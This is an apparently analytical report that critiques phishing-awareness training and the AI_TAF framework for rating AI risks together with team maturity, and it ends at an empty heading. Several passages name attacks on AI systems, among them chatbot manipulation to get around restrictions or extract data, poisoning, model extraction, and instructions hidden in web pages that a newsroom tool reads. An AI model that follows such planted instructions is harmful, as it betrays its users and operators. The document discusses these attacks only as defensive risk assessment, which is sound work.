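Training companies report much larger reductions. Davison (2026), in *Security awareness training can curb phishing*, reports that KnowBe4, which sells such training, analysed 42 million simulated attacks and found that a year of training reduced susceptibility in Africa by 79%. This before-and-after figure has the same problem as the hospital's hypothetical January and June emails, and a larger sample doesn't fix it. KnowBe4 also supplied the annual course in San Diego.

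Proofpoint, whose platform ran the hospital's fake emails, replied that the San Diego results were predictable from what scientists know about learning. That reply defends training in general but counts against the training people actually get, since two of the four versions came from Proofpoint's own library. IEEE Transmitter (2025) quotes Shaila Rana, a senior member of the engineers' association IEEE, in favour of immersive exercises such as workplace scenarios in virtual reality. Such exercises might work, and Ho and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that a very different method would, such as live instruction tailored to each person's misunderstandings. But a company would have to be able to afford it for everyone.

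They suspect that limited money is better spent on technical protection, especially password managers that won't fill in a password on the wrong site and hardware keys that staff need in addition to a password. Many organisations could still add such protection. *The gap was not the awareness* (Sataua, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly one in four security professionals said that multi-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity) was optional at their company. In the same survey, 44% said that an AI-driven phishing attack had got through in the past year. AI-written emails can lack the spelling mistakes and odd formatting that training teaches people to look for.

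### Are some people the problem?

A defender of user scores could accept all this and still argue that a firm needs to know who its riskiest employees are. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It covers 17 rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else, and most of this gap came from stable differences between people. A high-pressure job could produce such a difference, so the cause need not be personality.

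But most people don't click on any given email, so the safer group is much larger. At the university's average click rate of 12.5%, about three quarters of the clicks on the next email would come from people who had not clicked on the last one, and training only recent clickers would miss them.

In this study, training pages that encouraged people to report suspicious emails, or that explained how phishing plays on emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed the extra risk that followed a click. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased that risk. The pages were not assigned at random, so these results are promising but still need testing.

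### Employees as a detector

Phishing training is meant to stop every click, which is very hard. If an attacker emails 1,000 people, cutting the click rate from 14% to 12% still leaves 120 clicks, and the attacker may need only one. Reporting, by contrast, can work even if most recipients ignore the email, because one early report can alert the security team to it in hundreds of inboxes.

The 2021 trial by Lain and colleagues also tested employee reporting. The company added a button to Outlook, its email program, for reporting suspicious emails and gave it to about 21,000 employees, including some outside the trial. They sent 18,476 reports in 15 months, and the reporting rate did not fall. Only 29% of the trial's participants ever reported an email.

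About 10% of reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report the email, with a high probability of at least one report within five minutes. If people report independently, that probability is high with 25 reports, at 93%, but only 57% with 8. Within half an hour, the chance with 8 reports rises to about 94%.

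Employees' reports were 68% accurate on average, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. These figures seem to include the simulated phishing emails. Of the 7,191 other emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 18% were dangerous. With so many false alarms, employee reporting is useful only if the reports take little effort to check.

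Handling employees' reports took IT staff little work in this study. Software analysed every report in more depth than the ordinary email filter could, and staff decided only 689 cases themselves, about one and a half a day. They overruled the software in 50 of those cases.

During the last five months, employees sent 918 reports of real phishing. The researchers searched for similar emails and found 252 large campaigns with 28,830 messages. They infer that reports would have revealed these campaigns soon after they began, but they did not measure how many password thefts this prevented. A count of real campaigns is better evidence of the threat than a rating of Medium, and a company could use it in its next risk assessment.

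Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for nine of 17 fake emails. For those nine, the typical lead was about 30 minutes, which they think is too short without an automated response. They also doubt that reporting helps much against an email written for one particular person, since there may be nobody else to warn.

### What reporting needs

People need an easy way to report problems, including those that don't involve email. In interviews at an industrial company, *When technology is not enough* (2025) found that most staff knew the "report phishing" button and felt safe reporting incidents, but most were unsure how to report anything else or what was worth reporting. The doctor in the HRM example, who noticed that patient data was missing, would have had the same problem because there was no email to report.

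Someone with the authority to block the email for everyone then has to check the reports fast enough to use the half-hour's lead. In the 2021 trial, employees supplied the information, and the software and the IT department decided what to do with it. The employees' role is limited, but unlike a personality score, it uses what they notice.

Employees who report emails should also get a reply. In the 2021 trial, some employees heard back whenever they had correctly identified a malicious email, while others heard back only when they were wrong. The first group went on to report more. The comparison was not fully random, because people who had only ever reported harmless emails were moved into the second group, and many of them had reported just once. A prize seems to matter less than a reply. In the 2024 trial, Lain and colleagues found no benefit from promising a box of chocolates for a correct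 report.

In Hydari and colleagues' data, people who reported one fake email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. A company that never answers employees who regularly report emails could lose much of its warning system without noticing, particularly if it tracks only clicks. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks and its case for measuring reports and leaked passwords as well as clicks.

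Scoring people for their mistakes can discourage them from reporting. In the 2021 trial, 6% of the untrained participants who fell for a fake email reported it immediately afterwards. In a real attack, these reports would be among the most valuable, because the security team could reset the password before an attacker used it. But an employee is safer saying nothing if a report also lowers their score and is copied to their manager.

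## Rating an AI system together with its team

*AI_TAF* (Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues, June 2025) presents the AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework, a method for AI systems from the group behind HRM. The method scores whole teams instead of individual employees. An organisation rates what could go wrong with each part of an AI system, then raises or lowers the rating depending on how ready the responsible team is to deal with it.

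Rating an AI system together with its team rests on the idea that trust is "a joint property of the AI system and its human stewards". For example, the same X-ray software is safer in a hospital whose technician knows that it misses small tumours on portable images than in one where nobody knows this. AI_TAF adds a team score that changes the risk rating, and most of its problems come from letting a good score lower the rating.

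### The forerunner, AI-TMF

*Towards a Human-Centric AI Trustworthiness Risk Management Framework* (Kioskli, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) outlined the group's earlier framework, AI-TMF, which would combine four assessments. Software would check for signs of unfairness and, separately, for drops in accuracy and robustness. A simulation would estimate how the AI system's decisions affected the organisation around it. Anonymous profiles would cover users' personality, social behaviour, technical awareness and motivation, and the triggers that prompt them to act, an idea from the Fogg model, which HRM also uses. When a rating got worse, the software would recalculate the risks and suggest controls for human operators to choose from.

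AI-TMF was a theoretical design and had no rule for how a user's profile should change a risk rating. But it gave outsiders a larger role than HRM does. Citizens and other stakeholders would attend co-creation sessions to check that the fairness software met their expectations and to help create its training data. They might well spot problems that engineers miss. One of the paper's examples is training data that is free of demographic bias but inaccessible to disabled people.

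AI_TAF supplied the missing rule and shifted attention from users' values to the competence of the people who build and run the system. None of its phases includes a session with citizens. It became a main product of the FAITH project. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the EU's summary of FAITH's work up to June 2025, describes a first release with more than 50 metrics and indicators.

### Six phases, with a chatbot as the example

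Seralidou and colleagues demonstrate the framework on a small online shop's chatbot, which answers customers' questions, processes orders and gives troubleshooting instructions. One administrator runs the chatbot and counts as its asset owner.

Phase 1, cartography, starts from the system's purpose, lifecycle stage (such as design or operation), assets and the teams that own them. It produces a diagram of the assets, a list of existing controls, a score for each team and a criticality level. A system that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk gets the top level, while the chatbot gets the lowest. An organisation with good intelligence on its attackers can score them too. The shop's administrator scores High, and its attackers, known from earlier criminal investigations, score Very High.

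The shop also decides which dimensions of trustworthiness it cares about and how much risk it will tolerate. It chooses robustness and fairness but not privacy, although the chatbot handles orders. Management will treat Very High risks at once, postpone High ones until next year, and accept the rest.

In phase 2, the assessor lists threats from a public catalogue, such as OWASP's for AI, and uses logs and past incidents to rate how often each is likely to occur. The scale runs from 1 (once in ten years) to 5 (twice a year), and an organisation can make it stricter for a critical system.

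Phase 3 rates the harm each threat on that list would do to each chosen dimension, then averages the ratings. An average can hide a serious problem. A threat rated 5 for fairness and 1 for robustness averages 3, the same as one that would do moderate damage to both.

Phase 4 compares the controls already in place with those available and produces a vulnerability level for each threat. If the organisation has none of the available controls, the vulnerability is 5. If it has more than 80% of them, the vulnerability is 1. Every control counts equally, however much it protects, and the result depends on how the assessor counts them. Against data poisoning, in which someone adds malicious data to the training set, the example lists six measures, one of which is "use of tools". The shop has two of the six, or 33%, so its vulnerability is High. Without the vague item, it would have two of five,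 or 40%, which is on the border with the next level down, Substantial.

In Phase 5, the assessor multiplies the three ratings, as in the ordinary formula, and converts the product into a risk level, R. Products up to 24 are Low, 25 to 50 Medium, 51 to 75 High, and 76 to 125 Very High. Of the 125 possible combinations of ratings, 77 are Low and only seven are Very High. The assessor then adjusts the level for the team and, optionally, the attacker.

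In phase 6, the organisation uses these levels to choose technical controls from the catalogues and social controls that suit the team's score, and records both. The chatbot example stops before this phase.

### Scoring the team

The team maturity score (tAIP) comes from a questionnaire on dimensions such as proactivity, responsibility, ethics, innovation, resilience, collaboration, technical proficiency and compliance. Technical staff and other users get different questions on technical proficiency. Respondents mark how strongly they agree with each statement on a Likert scale. The assessor averages the answers within each dimension, weights the averages by each dimension's relevance to the organisation, and combines them into a level from 1 (Low) through Medium, Substantial and High to 5 (Very High).

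Strength in some dimensions can make up for weakness in others. With equal weights, a team that scores 4 on seven of these eight dimensions and 1 on technical proficiency averages 3.6, between Substantial and High, although its members may not know how to stop the system. Even if technical proficiency carried half the weight, the team would average 2.5, still above Medium. Seralidou and colleagues leave the weights to each organisation and set no minimum for any dimension. Later software for the questionnaire, described in *trustSense* (Kioskli, Fotis and colleagues, 2025), weights all dimensions equally.

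The AI_TAF paper is also unclear about whose opinion the score records. In one passage, a risk manager judges how far the team agrees with the statements, but the next few lines refer to the team's own responses. Elsewhere, the risk assessor holds workshops, with the asset owners' consent, to evaluate them anonymously, though the shop's administrator could not be anonymous in a team of one. A team may rate itself quite differently than an outsider would, especially when a good score lowers the risk the team has to answer for.

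### Two adjustment rules

The team rule moves every risk by one level:

- R − 1 level, if the team is Medium or better
- R + 1 level, if the team is below Medium

The attacker rule compares the team with the likely attacker:

- R − 1 level, if the team scores above the attacker
- R, if they score the same
- R + 1 level, if the team scores below the attacker

A level is one step on the scale, for example from Very High to High. Using levels is safer than using HRM's formula, which fails when a score is zero.

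An organisation that uses both rules needs to know whether the attacker rule applies to the original rating or the team-adjusted one. For data poisoning, Phase 4 of the example rates the shop's vulnerability as Substantial, so the risk is 5 × 3 × 4 = 60, which is High. The team is rated High and the attacker Very High, so the attacker rule adds a level. If the rule applies to the original rating, the risk becomes Very High and the shop treats it at once. If it applies to the team-adjusted rating, which is a level lower, the risk returns to High and the shop leaves it until next year.

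The formula contains R, the symbol for the original rating, but the sentence introducing it speaks of refining the calculation further, which suggests that the two adjustments add up. The results table has to settle the matter:

| Threat to the chatbot | T × V × I | Original rating | After team rule | Final rating | Under the shop's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | Very High | High | Very High | Treat now |
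| Data poisoning | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 | Very High | High | Very High | Treat now |
| Model evasion | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 | Low | Very Low | Medium | Absorb |
| Model extraction | 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 | Very High | High | Very High | Treat now |
| Model inversion | 1 × 4 × 4 = 16 | Low | Very Low | Medium | Absorb |
| Inherited bias | 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 | Low | Very Low | Medium | Absorb |
| Overloading | 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 | Medium | Very Low | Substantial | Absorb |

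(Evasion means crafting inputs to get past a filter, extraction means copying the model by querying it repeatedly, and inversion means recovering private training data from its answers.)

The risks that start at Very High end there whether the attacker rule is applied to the original rating or the team-adjusted one, so only the other four rows show which rating the table uses. The team rule lowers all four to Very Low in the table, although the paper's risk scale stops at Low. Applying the attacker rule to that level would raise them only to Low. Instead, three end at Medium and overloading at Substantial, each one step above its original rating. (Overloading should have dropped only one step, from Medium to Low, but even from Low it would have reached only Medium.) The table therefore applies the attacker rule to the original rating, as does the trustSense paper, which describes incorporating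 the attacker's score into R.

The team rule has no effect once somebody scores the attacker, because the assessor works out the team-adjusted rating but then does not use it.

### How much the result owes to the administrator

Seralidou and colleagues conclude that the table "reveals how the risk calculation depends on human element consideration". However, the final ratings would be the same if the administrator had scored Low. The attacker is rated Very High, and any team rated below that adds one level to each risk, so the shop could train its administrator from Low to High without changing any final rating.

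The attacker's skill raises the ratings of all seven risks, including inherited bias, in which the model learns unfair patterns from its training data. But this bias can occur without anyone attacking the chatbot, and a more skilled attacker does not make it worse.

Inherited bias also shows a problem with rating threats by how often they occur. The shop rates its frequency as Low, meaning once in ten years, but a chatbot that has learned to treat some customers unfairly may do so every day. Changing the frequency rating from 1 to 5 raises the product from 20 to 100, which is Very High. The shop has none of the listed controls against bias, yet its policy is to absorb the risk.

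Some mistakes in the table affect decisions. Model extraction scores 32, which is Medium on the paper's scale. Because the table mislabels it, the shop would treat it at once. For model evasion, the vulnerability is rated Very High in phase 4 because no controls are in place, but Substantial in the final table. With the phase 4 rating, the product would be 40 and the original level would be Medium.

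The risk scale has only four levels and goes straight from Medium to High, but the results table inserts "Substantial" between them. With the mistakes corrected, three of the seven threats (extraction, evasion and overloading) start at Medium and rise one step. The shop absorbs all three if that step is Substantial, but treats them next year if it is High.

### A good team in place of missing controls

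The attacker score is optional, and many small firms will lack the threat intelligence to produce one. Without it, the team rule determines the rating. The chatbot's worst threat is manipulation, where someone writes inputs to deceive the model, get around its restrictions or extract sensitive data. The shop expects this about twice a year, has none of the listed controls and rates the impact at the maximum, so the risk scores 125 out of 125. Because the administrator scores High, the rating falls to High and the shop postpones treatment until next year.

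The team rule lowers every risk rating by one level if the team is rated Medium or better, so no risk can stay at Very High. The shop treats only Very High risks immediately, so a shop with this policy and a reasonably good administrator would never have to install a missing control right away.

The team arguably deserves some credit, because a skilled administrator may notice odd conversations and switch the chatbot off before much harm is done, and a small shop cannot afford every control on the list. But how much the team can help depends on the threat. An administrator might see within minutes that somebody is overloading the chatbot, but model extraction can look like ordinary questions, and bias may not be visible in any one conversation. A manipulated chatbot could also give away data in a single reply at night, when nobody is watching. The rule gives the same credit in all these cases,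 whether or not the team could detect the problem and act in time.

The rating may also give a team some credit twice for the same controls. A mature team is more likely to have installed controls, and each control already lowers the vulnerability rating. The team score would then lower the risk again.

The threshold at Medium is a further problem. AI_TAF lowers the risk rating by one level for a Medium team, even though it describes such a team as having "significant gaps" in its maturity and recommends intensive workshops and strict access limits for it. It raises the rating by one level for a Low team, which faces "substantial challenges". An assessor who cannot decide between those two descriptions is therefore choosing between ratings two levels apart. A Very High team gets the same one-level reduction as a Medium one, so improving beyond Medium does not lower the rating further.

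Every team score changes the risk rating, so an organisation can keep the original rating only by not scoring its team, which the framework allows. An organisation that suspects its team would score Low therefore has a reason to skip the questionnaire, and one that expects at least Medium has a reason to use it.

Most of these problems would disappear under a one-sided rule, in which a weak team raises the risk rating and a capable one leaves it unchanged. Training could then remove the penalty for a weak team but could never replace a technical control. The organisation could still cite a strong team as a reason to postpone a treatment, but someone would have to make that argument openly and for a particular threat.

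### The group's defence

Seralidou and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism. They describe the risk score as an ordinal index for setting priorities and say that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% likelihood. They call the one-level change a heuristic correction, not real subtraction, and acknowledge that the steps on such scales may be unequal. The team scoring is also a heuristic for now, and they plan to validate its dimensions.

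They also show the separate ratings in the report. A threat rated 5 × 4 × 1 and one rated 1 × 4 × 5 both score 20, but the first is frequent and nearly harmless while the second is rare and severe, so they advise risk owners to look at the components before choosing a treatment. This is good advice, since someone who saw three fives beside "manipulation" might well overrule the postponement. But the shop's policy refers only to the final level, and a busy manager may not read the separate ratings.

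When one team owns everything and faces one attacker, as in the example, both rules move all the risks in the same direction. They cannot put one risk ahead of another and can only erase differences at the ends of the scale. But they do change which risks cross the shop's thresholds for spending money, and for that purpose each risk's level has to mean something on its own. The defence that the scores only set priorities therefore does not fit the example either.

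When an organisation has several teams, including their ratings can change the order in which it deals with risks, though not always for a good reason. Suppose a hospital's X-ray software is a High risk with a team rated Medium, and its appointment chatbot is a Medium risk with a team rated Low. On the four-level scale, the X-ray software drops to Medium and the chatbot rises to High. The hospital would then deal with the chatbot first because the chatbot's team has "substantial challenges" and the X-ray team has "significant gaps".

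Seralidou and colleagues admit that a shop's chatbot is much simpler than a system in health care or finance, and that they need extensive workshops with AI teams to agree on the maturity scale and its suggested measures. They leave pilots and comparisons with other frameworks to future work. CORDIS reports workshops and dry runs with stakeholders from FAITH's seven pilots, which led to changes in the tools' requirements and usability. Such feedback can show whether people can use a questionnaire, but testing the adjustment rules would require checking whether teams with better scores have fewer or less harmful failures.

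### What has to be true beforehand

AI_TAF assumes that the computers hosting the AI system are secure, for example because the organisation holds an ISO 27001 certificate. It also assumes that the training data comes from certified sources, that every AI asset has an owner, and that somebody leads the assessment. The system is assumed to be either isolated or connected only to an equally well-protected environment.

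These conditions narrow the problem to risks specific to AI, which is reasonable for a large company with a security department, but they fit the example badly. A customer-service chatbot has to accept messages from anyone, and attackers can use those messages to manipulate it. Under the framework, certified data should minimise poisoning, but the shop rates poisoning as a threat that occurs twice a year. Even the assumption about owners can fail, as it would have for the car whose safety engineers insisted it contained no machine learning.

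The list of threats is also incomplete. Six of the seven are things an attacker could do, and the other is inherited bias. But a chatbot can give a customer wrong troubleshooting instructions without either, and that is probably the most likely failure for most customers. The Greek company ATC built TrustGuard, the checklist software that helps assessors apply FAITH's risk method. ATC acknowledges in *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework* that many such tools still have difficulty with generative AI, including its made-up answers.

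The ratings also do not capture how a fault spreads. Phase 1 produces a diagram of how the assets depend on one another, but the formula rates each asset separately. Researchers have since applied the framework to a school platform and a newsroom tool. *Towards a Trustworthy AI Solution for Disinformation Detection* (Tsalapati, Giotis and colleagues, 2026), which assesses the newsroom tool, calls the framework's first version a "first attempt" that leaves out such cascading effects.

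### People without a score or a say

The example scores only the administrator on the shop's side. It does not score the managers who decide to postpone High risks, although the framework lists business leaders among the participants in an AI system. It also does not score the assessor, whose judgement affects every rating. It leaves out the people who built the chatbot because the assessment covers only the chatbot's operation.

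Customers have no part in the example. Under the framework, end users report problems and comment on performance, but no phase specifies how their reports should change a rating. The shop's owners chose the dimensions that interested them, and management chose how much risk to accept, so a customer whom the chatbot treats unfairly bears a risk that management accepted. CORDIS presents co-creation with end users and affected communities as a key innovation of FAITH, yet a company could complete all six phases without speaking to either group.

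AI_TAF handles reassessment better than HRM. Under AI_TAF, organisations should repeat the process at each stage of the system's life, return to earlier phases when new threats emerge, and record what they learn. But it sets no date or triggering event for reassessment. The administrator's score applies to one person, so the shop's ratings are out of date as soon as she leaves.

The framework also recommends measures to improve teams at each level, from regular training for the best to complete retraining for the weakest. One measure bars a Low team from accessing the model without special permission. This makes sense for a careless developer on a large project, but it could leave a system with nobody in charge if the team is also the asset owner responsible for overseeing it. If the shop's administrator had scored Low, for example, the only person who could stop the chatbot would have needed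 permission to access it.

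## AI_TAF applied to a school platform and a newsroom tool

The FAITH project, which began in January 2024 and runs for four years, is testing AI_TAF in seven pilots covering education, media, transport, health care, active ageing, wastewater treatment and underwater drones. Each pilot has an initial phase, a larger replication phase, and a follow-up after the project ends. The first two published assessments, of a school platform and a tool for journalists, come from a workshop in August 2026.

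The other pilots have not published comparable results. CORDIS's *Fostering Artificial Intelligence Trust for Humans*, which lists the project's publications, includes no other pilot assessment. The transport pilot plans to use cameras on Italian trains to count passengers and spot unattended objects. Leone, Carboni and colleagues wrote in *Towards Trustworthy AI in the Public Transport Domain* (2025) that it was too early for validated results. SINTEF's *FAITH* describes software that predicts nitrogen removal at Norway's largest wastewater plant, with field trials still to come.

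Neither assessment is independent. FAITH funded both, and their lead authors helped write the project's report on the method. The *Preface to the Proceedings of TRUST-AI 2026* (2026) names three of their authors among the workshop's organisers. Three reviewers read each paper, but the organisers recruited most reviewers from people who had submitted papers.

### The school platform

The platform teaches science in secondary schools through guided activities, such as an experiment with a pendulum. It has three AI components:

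- The Learning Companion is a chatbot that sorts pupils' messages into 11 types, such as giving an answer or asking for a hint, and adapts the lesson to each pupil's running score.
- The Student Performance Classifier rates pupils as Low, Moderate or High.
- Learning Recommendations looks for activities in which pupils struggle or lose interest and suggests changes, which the teacher can accept, modify or reject.

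In *An Empirical Study of Assessing and Mitigating Trustworthiness of Educational AI*, Anagnostopoulou, Grammatikos and colleagues describe how teachers and developers contributed to the assessment. Teachers rated how serious a failure would be in each of seven dimensions of trustworthiness, such as fairness and privacy, by answering one question per dimension. They rated validity and reliability high because a misclassified pupil could suffer, and explainability high because teachers need to understand a suggestion to judge it. Developers described the components, identified threats and listed existing controls. Risk assessors then scored the likelihood of each threat, combined the ratings, and marked each proposed control as treated, postponed or ignored.

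The assessors classed the platform as high-risk under the EU AI Act. These were the main risks they found:

| Threat | Highest rating | Controls adopted | Controls postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure or malfunction | Very High | Accuracy checks, formal risk analysis | |
| Model drift (accuracy worsens as conditions change) | Very High | Accuracy checks | Drift detection for recommendations |
| Human error | Very High | Teacher review, named owners, version records | Estimates of the software's uncertainty |
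| Evasion | Very High | None listed specifically | Fairness tests |
| Biased recommendations | Very High | Teacher review, tracking how many suggestions teachers accept | Automated bias detection, fairness audits |
| Misinformation | High | Teacher review, suggestions based on teachers' own materials | |

Fairness tests are an odd control for evasion, because they would not stop someone from crafting inputs to fool the classifier. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues call the control against drift continuous monitoring, but they report only one set of test results each for the chatbot and the classifier. Drift happens over time, so a single test cannot detect it.

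### What the accuracy figures measure

The chatbot correctly classified all 85 messages in its test set, or about eight per type. A chatbot with a true error rate of 3.5% would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score on a test this size.

The classifier was right about 147 of the 152 pupils in its test (96.7%). The developers had trained it on 607 others, and all 759 had done the same pendulum activity, so it may do worse on other activities. The answers counted as correct came from a rule that starts with a pupil's achievement and lowers the category by one if the pupil seemed disengaged in two phases of the activity, or by two if it was three or more. The classifier's inputs included scores that already contained engagement penalties, and these were among the inputs it relied on most. The test therefore shows that the classifier can reproduce the rule, but not that the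 pupils it rates Low are the ones who need help.

Teachers accepted 80% of the recommendations without substantial revision. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues do not report how many recommendations or teachers this figure covers.

They present all three figures as results achieved after the controls were in place, but give no earlier figures. The classifier might have scored 96.7% before the assessment. Some of the controls, such as naming an owner for each component, could not have changed its accuracy. Others, such as the rule that teachers write the lesson scenarios, are part of the platform's basic design, and it is unclear which controls the assessment introduced.

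To show an improvement, the team would have to test the same models on the same data with and without the new controls. It could at least rate the risks again afterwards, but it has left that for the replication phase.

### Capable teachers, frequent errors

The assessors rated the teachers' maturity as Very High, but also rated human error as a Very High risk for all three components. Both ratings can be right, because a capable teacher with thirty pupils and ten minutes to prepare may still approve a bad suggestion, and developers make mistakes too. If so, the maturity score is a poor guide to how often people will make mistakes.

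It is also unclear how the maturity score affected the results. Under AI_TAF's team rule, the teachers' score would lower a Very High risk to High. The published ratings may predate this adjustment, or the assessors may have treated the developers, whose score they do not report, as the owners of the components. Using the teachers' score would have lowered the risk of human error because the teachers, who were expected to catch the errors, had scored well.

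The platform relies heavily on those people. Teacher review is one of the listed protections against wrong recommendations, misinformation and unfairness. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues link the high risk of human error to the lack of uncertainty estimates, which teachers could use to judge when to doubt the software. Adding these estimates is one of the controls they postponed.

The paper does not report testing whether teachers notice a bad recommendation. The 80% acceptance rate could mean that the suggestions were good, or reflect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when there is reason to reject it. Adding some deliberately bad suggestions to the teachers' queue, before any reached pupils, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

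### Fairness without data on groups

The team postponed three fairness controls for the classifier and five for the recommendations, including the uncertainty estimates. It explained that it could not compare groups of pupils because the data included no demographic attributes, such as sex or ethnicity.

Anagnostopoulou and colleagues nevertheless write that an initial check confirmed the classifier had no systematic bias. The check counted the pupils in each performance category. If the classifier rated 60 out of 200 pupils Low, and half of the 200 were girls, the check would give the same result whether the 60 were 30 girls and 30 boys or 50 girls and 10 boys.

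The team plans to collect data from pupils in several countries during the replication phase, which will allow comparisons between countries. But to compare girls with boys, or disabled pupils with others, someone would have to record each pupil's sex and disability status. The assessors rated the privacy risk as low partly because the platform stores no sensitive personal data, so collecting it for fairness tests might well raise that risk. The added risk is probably justified for a system that sorts children by performance, but the team would have to reopen the privacy assessment.

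Until then, the recommendations component relies on teachers' reviews and acceptance rates to detect unfairness. A teacher who does not notice that an activity disadvantages some pupils will accept it like any other.

Anagnostopoulou and colleagues do not mention consulting pupils or parents. They say that the teachers' answers let the assessors judge threats from the perspective of "those directly affected", but the classifier rates the pupils. Pupils might have questioned the engagement penalty, for example, because someone who stops responding may be bored, but may also be sharing a computer or struggling with the language.

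### The newsroom tool

The second assessment covers the Intelligent Coaching application, which helps journalists check articles for false claims and hate speech. Its Claim Detection component picks out claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. Two other components look for evidence against a claim, one in a stored database of fact-checks and the other on the web. A fourth component flags hate speech and sorts it into categories such as racism and sexism. The tool's language models run on the servers of an outside company, Groq.

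Tsalapati and colleagues carried out only the first four of AI_TAF's six phases, so they did not calculate risks or choose countermeasures. They also left human vulnerabilities for later and reported no maturity score for any team. The assessment therefore lacks the feature that most distinguishes AI_TAF from ordinary methods.

In 17 workshops, 75 media professionals rated how much damage various failures would do. They rated the damage from a privacy breach as Very High, because journalists might give the tool unpublished reports or confidential documents. They rated the damage from unfairness and from poor accuracy or robustness as High.

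The developers and a risk assessor rated the likelihood of each threat themselves, using published research where they could find any. They rated the component that searches the web as the most vulnerable. An attacker can hide instructions to the language model in a web page, and the raters expected this kind of poisoning more than once a year. They judged the stored database much safer from most attacks, although they expected someone to plant false entries in it about once a year.

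Their ratings for privacy are less convincing. They expected the components for claims and hate speech to leak data only once in five years, citing Groq's security measures. They also considered targeted attacks improbable, partly because the tool only assists journalists, which gives it low criticality under the AI Act. But that classification is based on the tool's use, and an attacker looking for a journalist's source would care about the documents passing through it.

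### The limits the assessors found

Because AI_TAF does not cover how faults spread, Tsalapati and colleagues assessed the tool "in isolation", meaning one component at a time. If Claim Detection drops the word "not" when it rewrites a claim, for example, the next component could find a sound fact-check of something the article never said. Neither component's own rating would capture this error.

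The school assessment has the same limitation. The chatbot's data feeds the classifier, whose ratings influence the recommendations, so pupils placed in the wrong category could keep getting unsuitable activities. Both teams plan to assess their systems as a whole next time.

AI_TAF's approach to vulnerability also suits the newsroom tool badly, because the tool's developers do not control the language models. Tsalapati and colleagues went through a list of controls that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published in 2021. The list has 22 controls, not counting repeats, and the developers could apply seven of them fully and two partly. The other 13 include cleaning the training data and making sure the model is unbiased. The developers could demand some of these from their suppliers but would have to accept a supplier's assurance for the rest.

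This makes AI_TAF's vulnerability score hard to interpret, since it depends on the share of available controls that are in place. If the 13 count as missing, a developer who does everything possible reaches only 41%. If they do not count, the same developer reaches 100% and gets the best possible score, although nobody may have checked the model for bias. Tsalapati and colleagues report which controls are applicable but not which the developers have adopted, so they do not have to decide whether to count the 13.

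The list of threats is out of date as well. Tsalapati and colleagues note that OWASP listed 17 new threats to language models and AI agents in 2025. Those relevant to the newsroom tool include false statements that spread from one step to the next and attacks that overwhelm the person who checks the output.

### Which changes came from users?

Neither paper traces a specific change in its system to something a user said in the assessment. In the newsroom case, the journalists' ratings could not affect a risk score because nobody calculated one. Tsalapati and colleagues write that they chose which weaknesses to present partly based on the journalists' main concerns. The journalists worried most about privacy, but the table of the most relevant threats leaves out data leaks and covers only evasion, malfunction, overloading, poisoning and human error.

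The teachers' ratings did enter the school platform's risk scores. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues do not publish the underlying numbers, so readers cannot tell whether different answers would have led to different controls.

Both teams mainly asked users to rate how serious a failure would be for the organisation. There is some reason to keep the questions narrow, since ATC, where Tsalapati works, reports that people without a technical background often struggle to understand a model's details and the trade-offs involved. But a journalist can describe how colleagues use the tool just before a deadline without understanding the language model. Based on desk research, the newsroom assessors rated staff's failure to report security incidents as a frequent threat for the hate-speech component, partly because staff may fear blame. They could have asked the 75 media professionals whether this was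 true.

User feedback has its clearest effect in the daily use of the school platform, where a recommendation does not reach the pupils if the teacher rejects it. This gives the teacher control over that lesson, but Anagnostopoulou and colleagues do not describe any way for a rejection to correct the software or prompt a reassessment of its risks.

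## Scoring a team's readiness to oversee AI

AI_TAF needs a maturity score for each team, which the trustSense software produces. Kioskli and colleagues presented trustSense in November 2025 as a way to measure "human oversight maturity", meaning how well prepared a team is to keep an AI system under control. It runs in a web browser, and respondents don't need an account. All five authors work for trustilio, which developed the tool and registered its name and logo, but they declare no conflict of interest.

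### Four questionnaires, 13 dimensions

Three of the four questionnaires score teams. One is for the technical teams that build AI systems, one for "domain users" such as doctors and financial analysts who rely on the systems' output, and one for cybersecurity staff. Investigators fill in the fourth, which rates a likely attacker's persistence, adaptability, expertise and resources using evidence from real or simulated incidents.

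The team questionnaires cover 13 dimensions, 12 of which are the same for everyone. Four of these concern how the team handles trouble: proactivity about threats, problem-solving, resilience after incidents, and adaptability. Four concern its conduct: ethics, integrity, privacy, and adherence to policy. The other four are collaboration, motivation, access to resources, and openness to interventions such as outside feedback.

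The last dimension, technical proficiency, depends on the role. For domain users, it covers whether they can interpret the system's output critically and recognise bias. This part of the questionnaire is the closest to oversight, but it makes up only a thirteenth of the score because trustSense weights all dimensions equally.

Kioskli and colleagues weighted the dimensions equally to keep the calculation transparent and avoid subjective bias. *Charting Trustworthiness* (Fotis, Kioskli and Seralidou, 2025) had proposed unequal weights for an earlier version. Its example gave 25% to responsibility and ethics, 15% to proactivity, and 20% each to technical proficiency, collaboration and privacy. These add up to 100%, leaving nothing for resilience or the other seven dimensions. Equal weights include every dimension, but each answer counts for more in a dimension with fewer questions. The earlier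 version has four questions on proactivity and one on integrity, so the integrity answer would count four times as much as each proactivity answer.

The questionnaire originally asked individuals about psychological traits and behaviour that affect trust in AI. Four experts helped develop it, and 35 FAITH project partners then reviewed it at a workshop. They thought scoring individuals might be useful where users had not been screened, but team readiness might matter more where staff were already trained and selected. Fotis and colleagues rewrote the questions to be about teams.

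### What the questions miss

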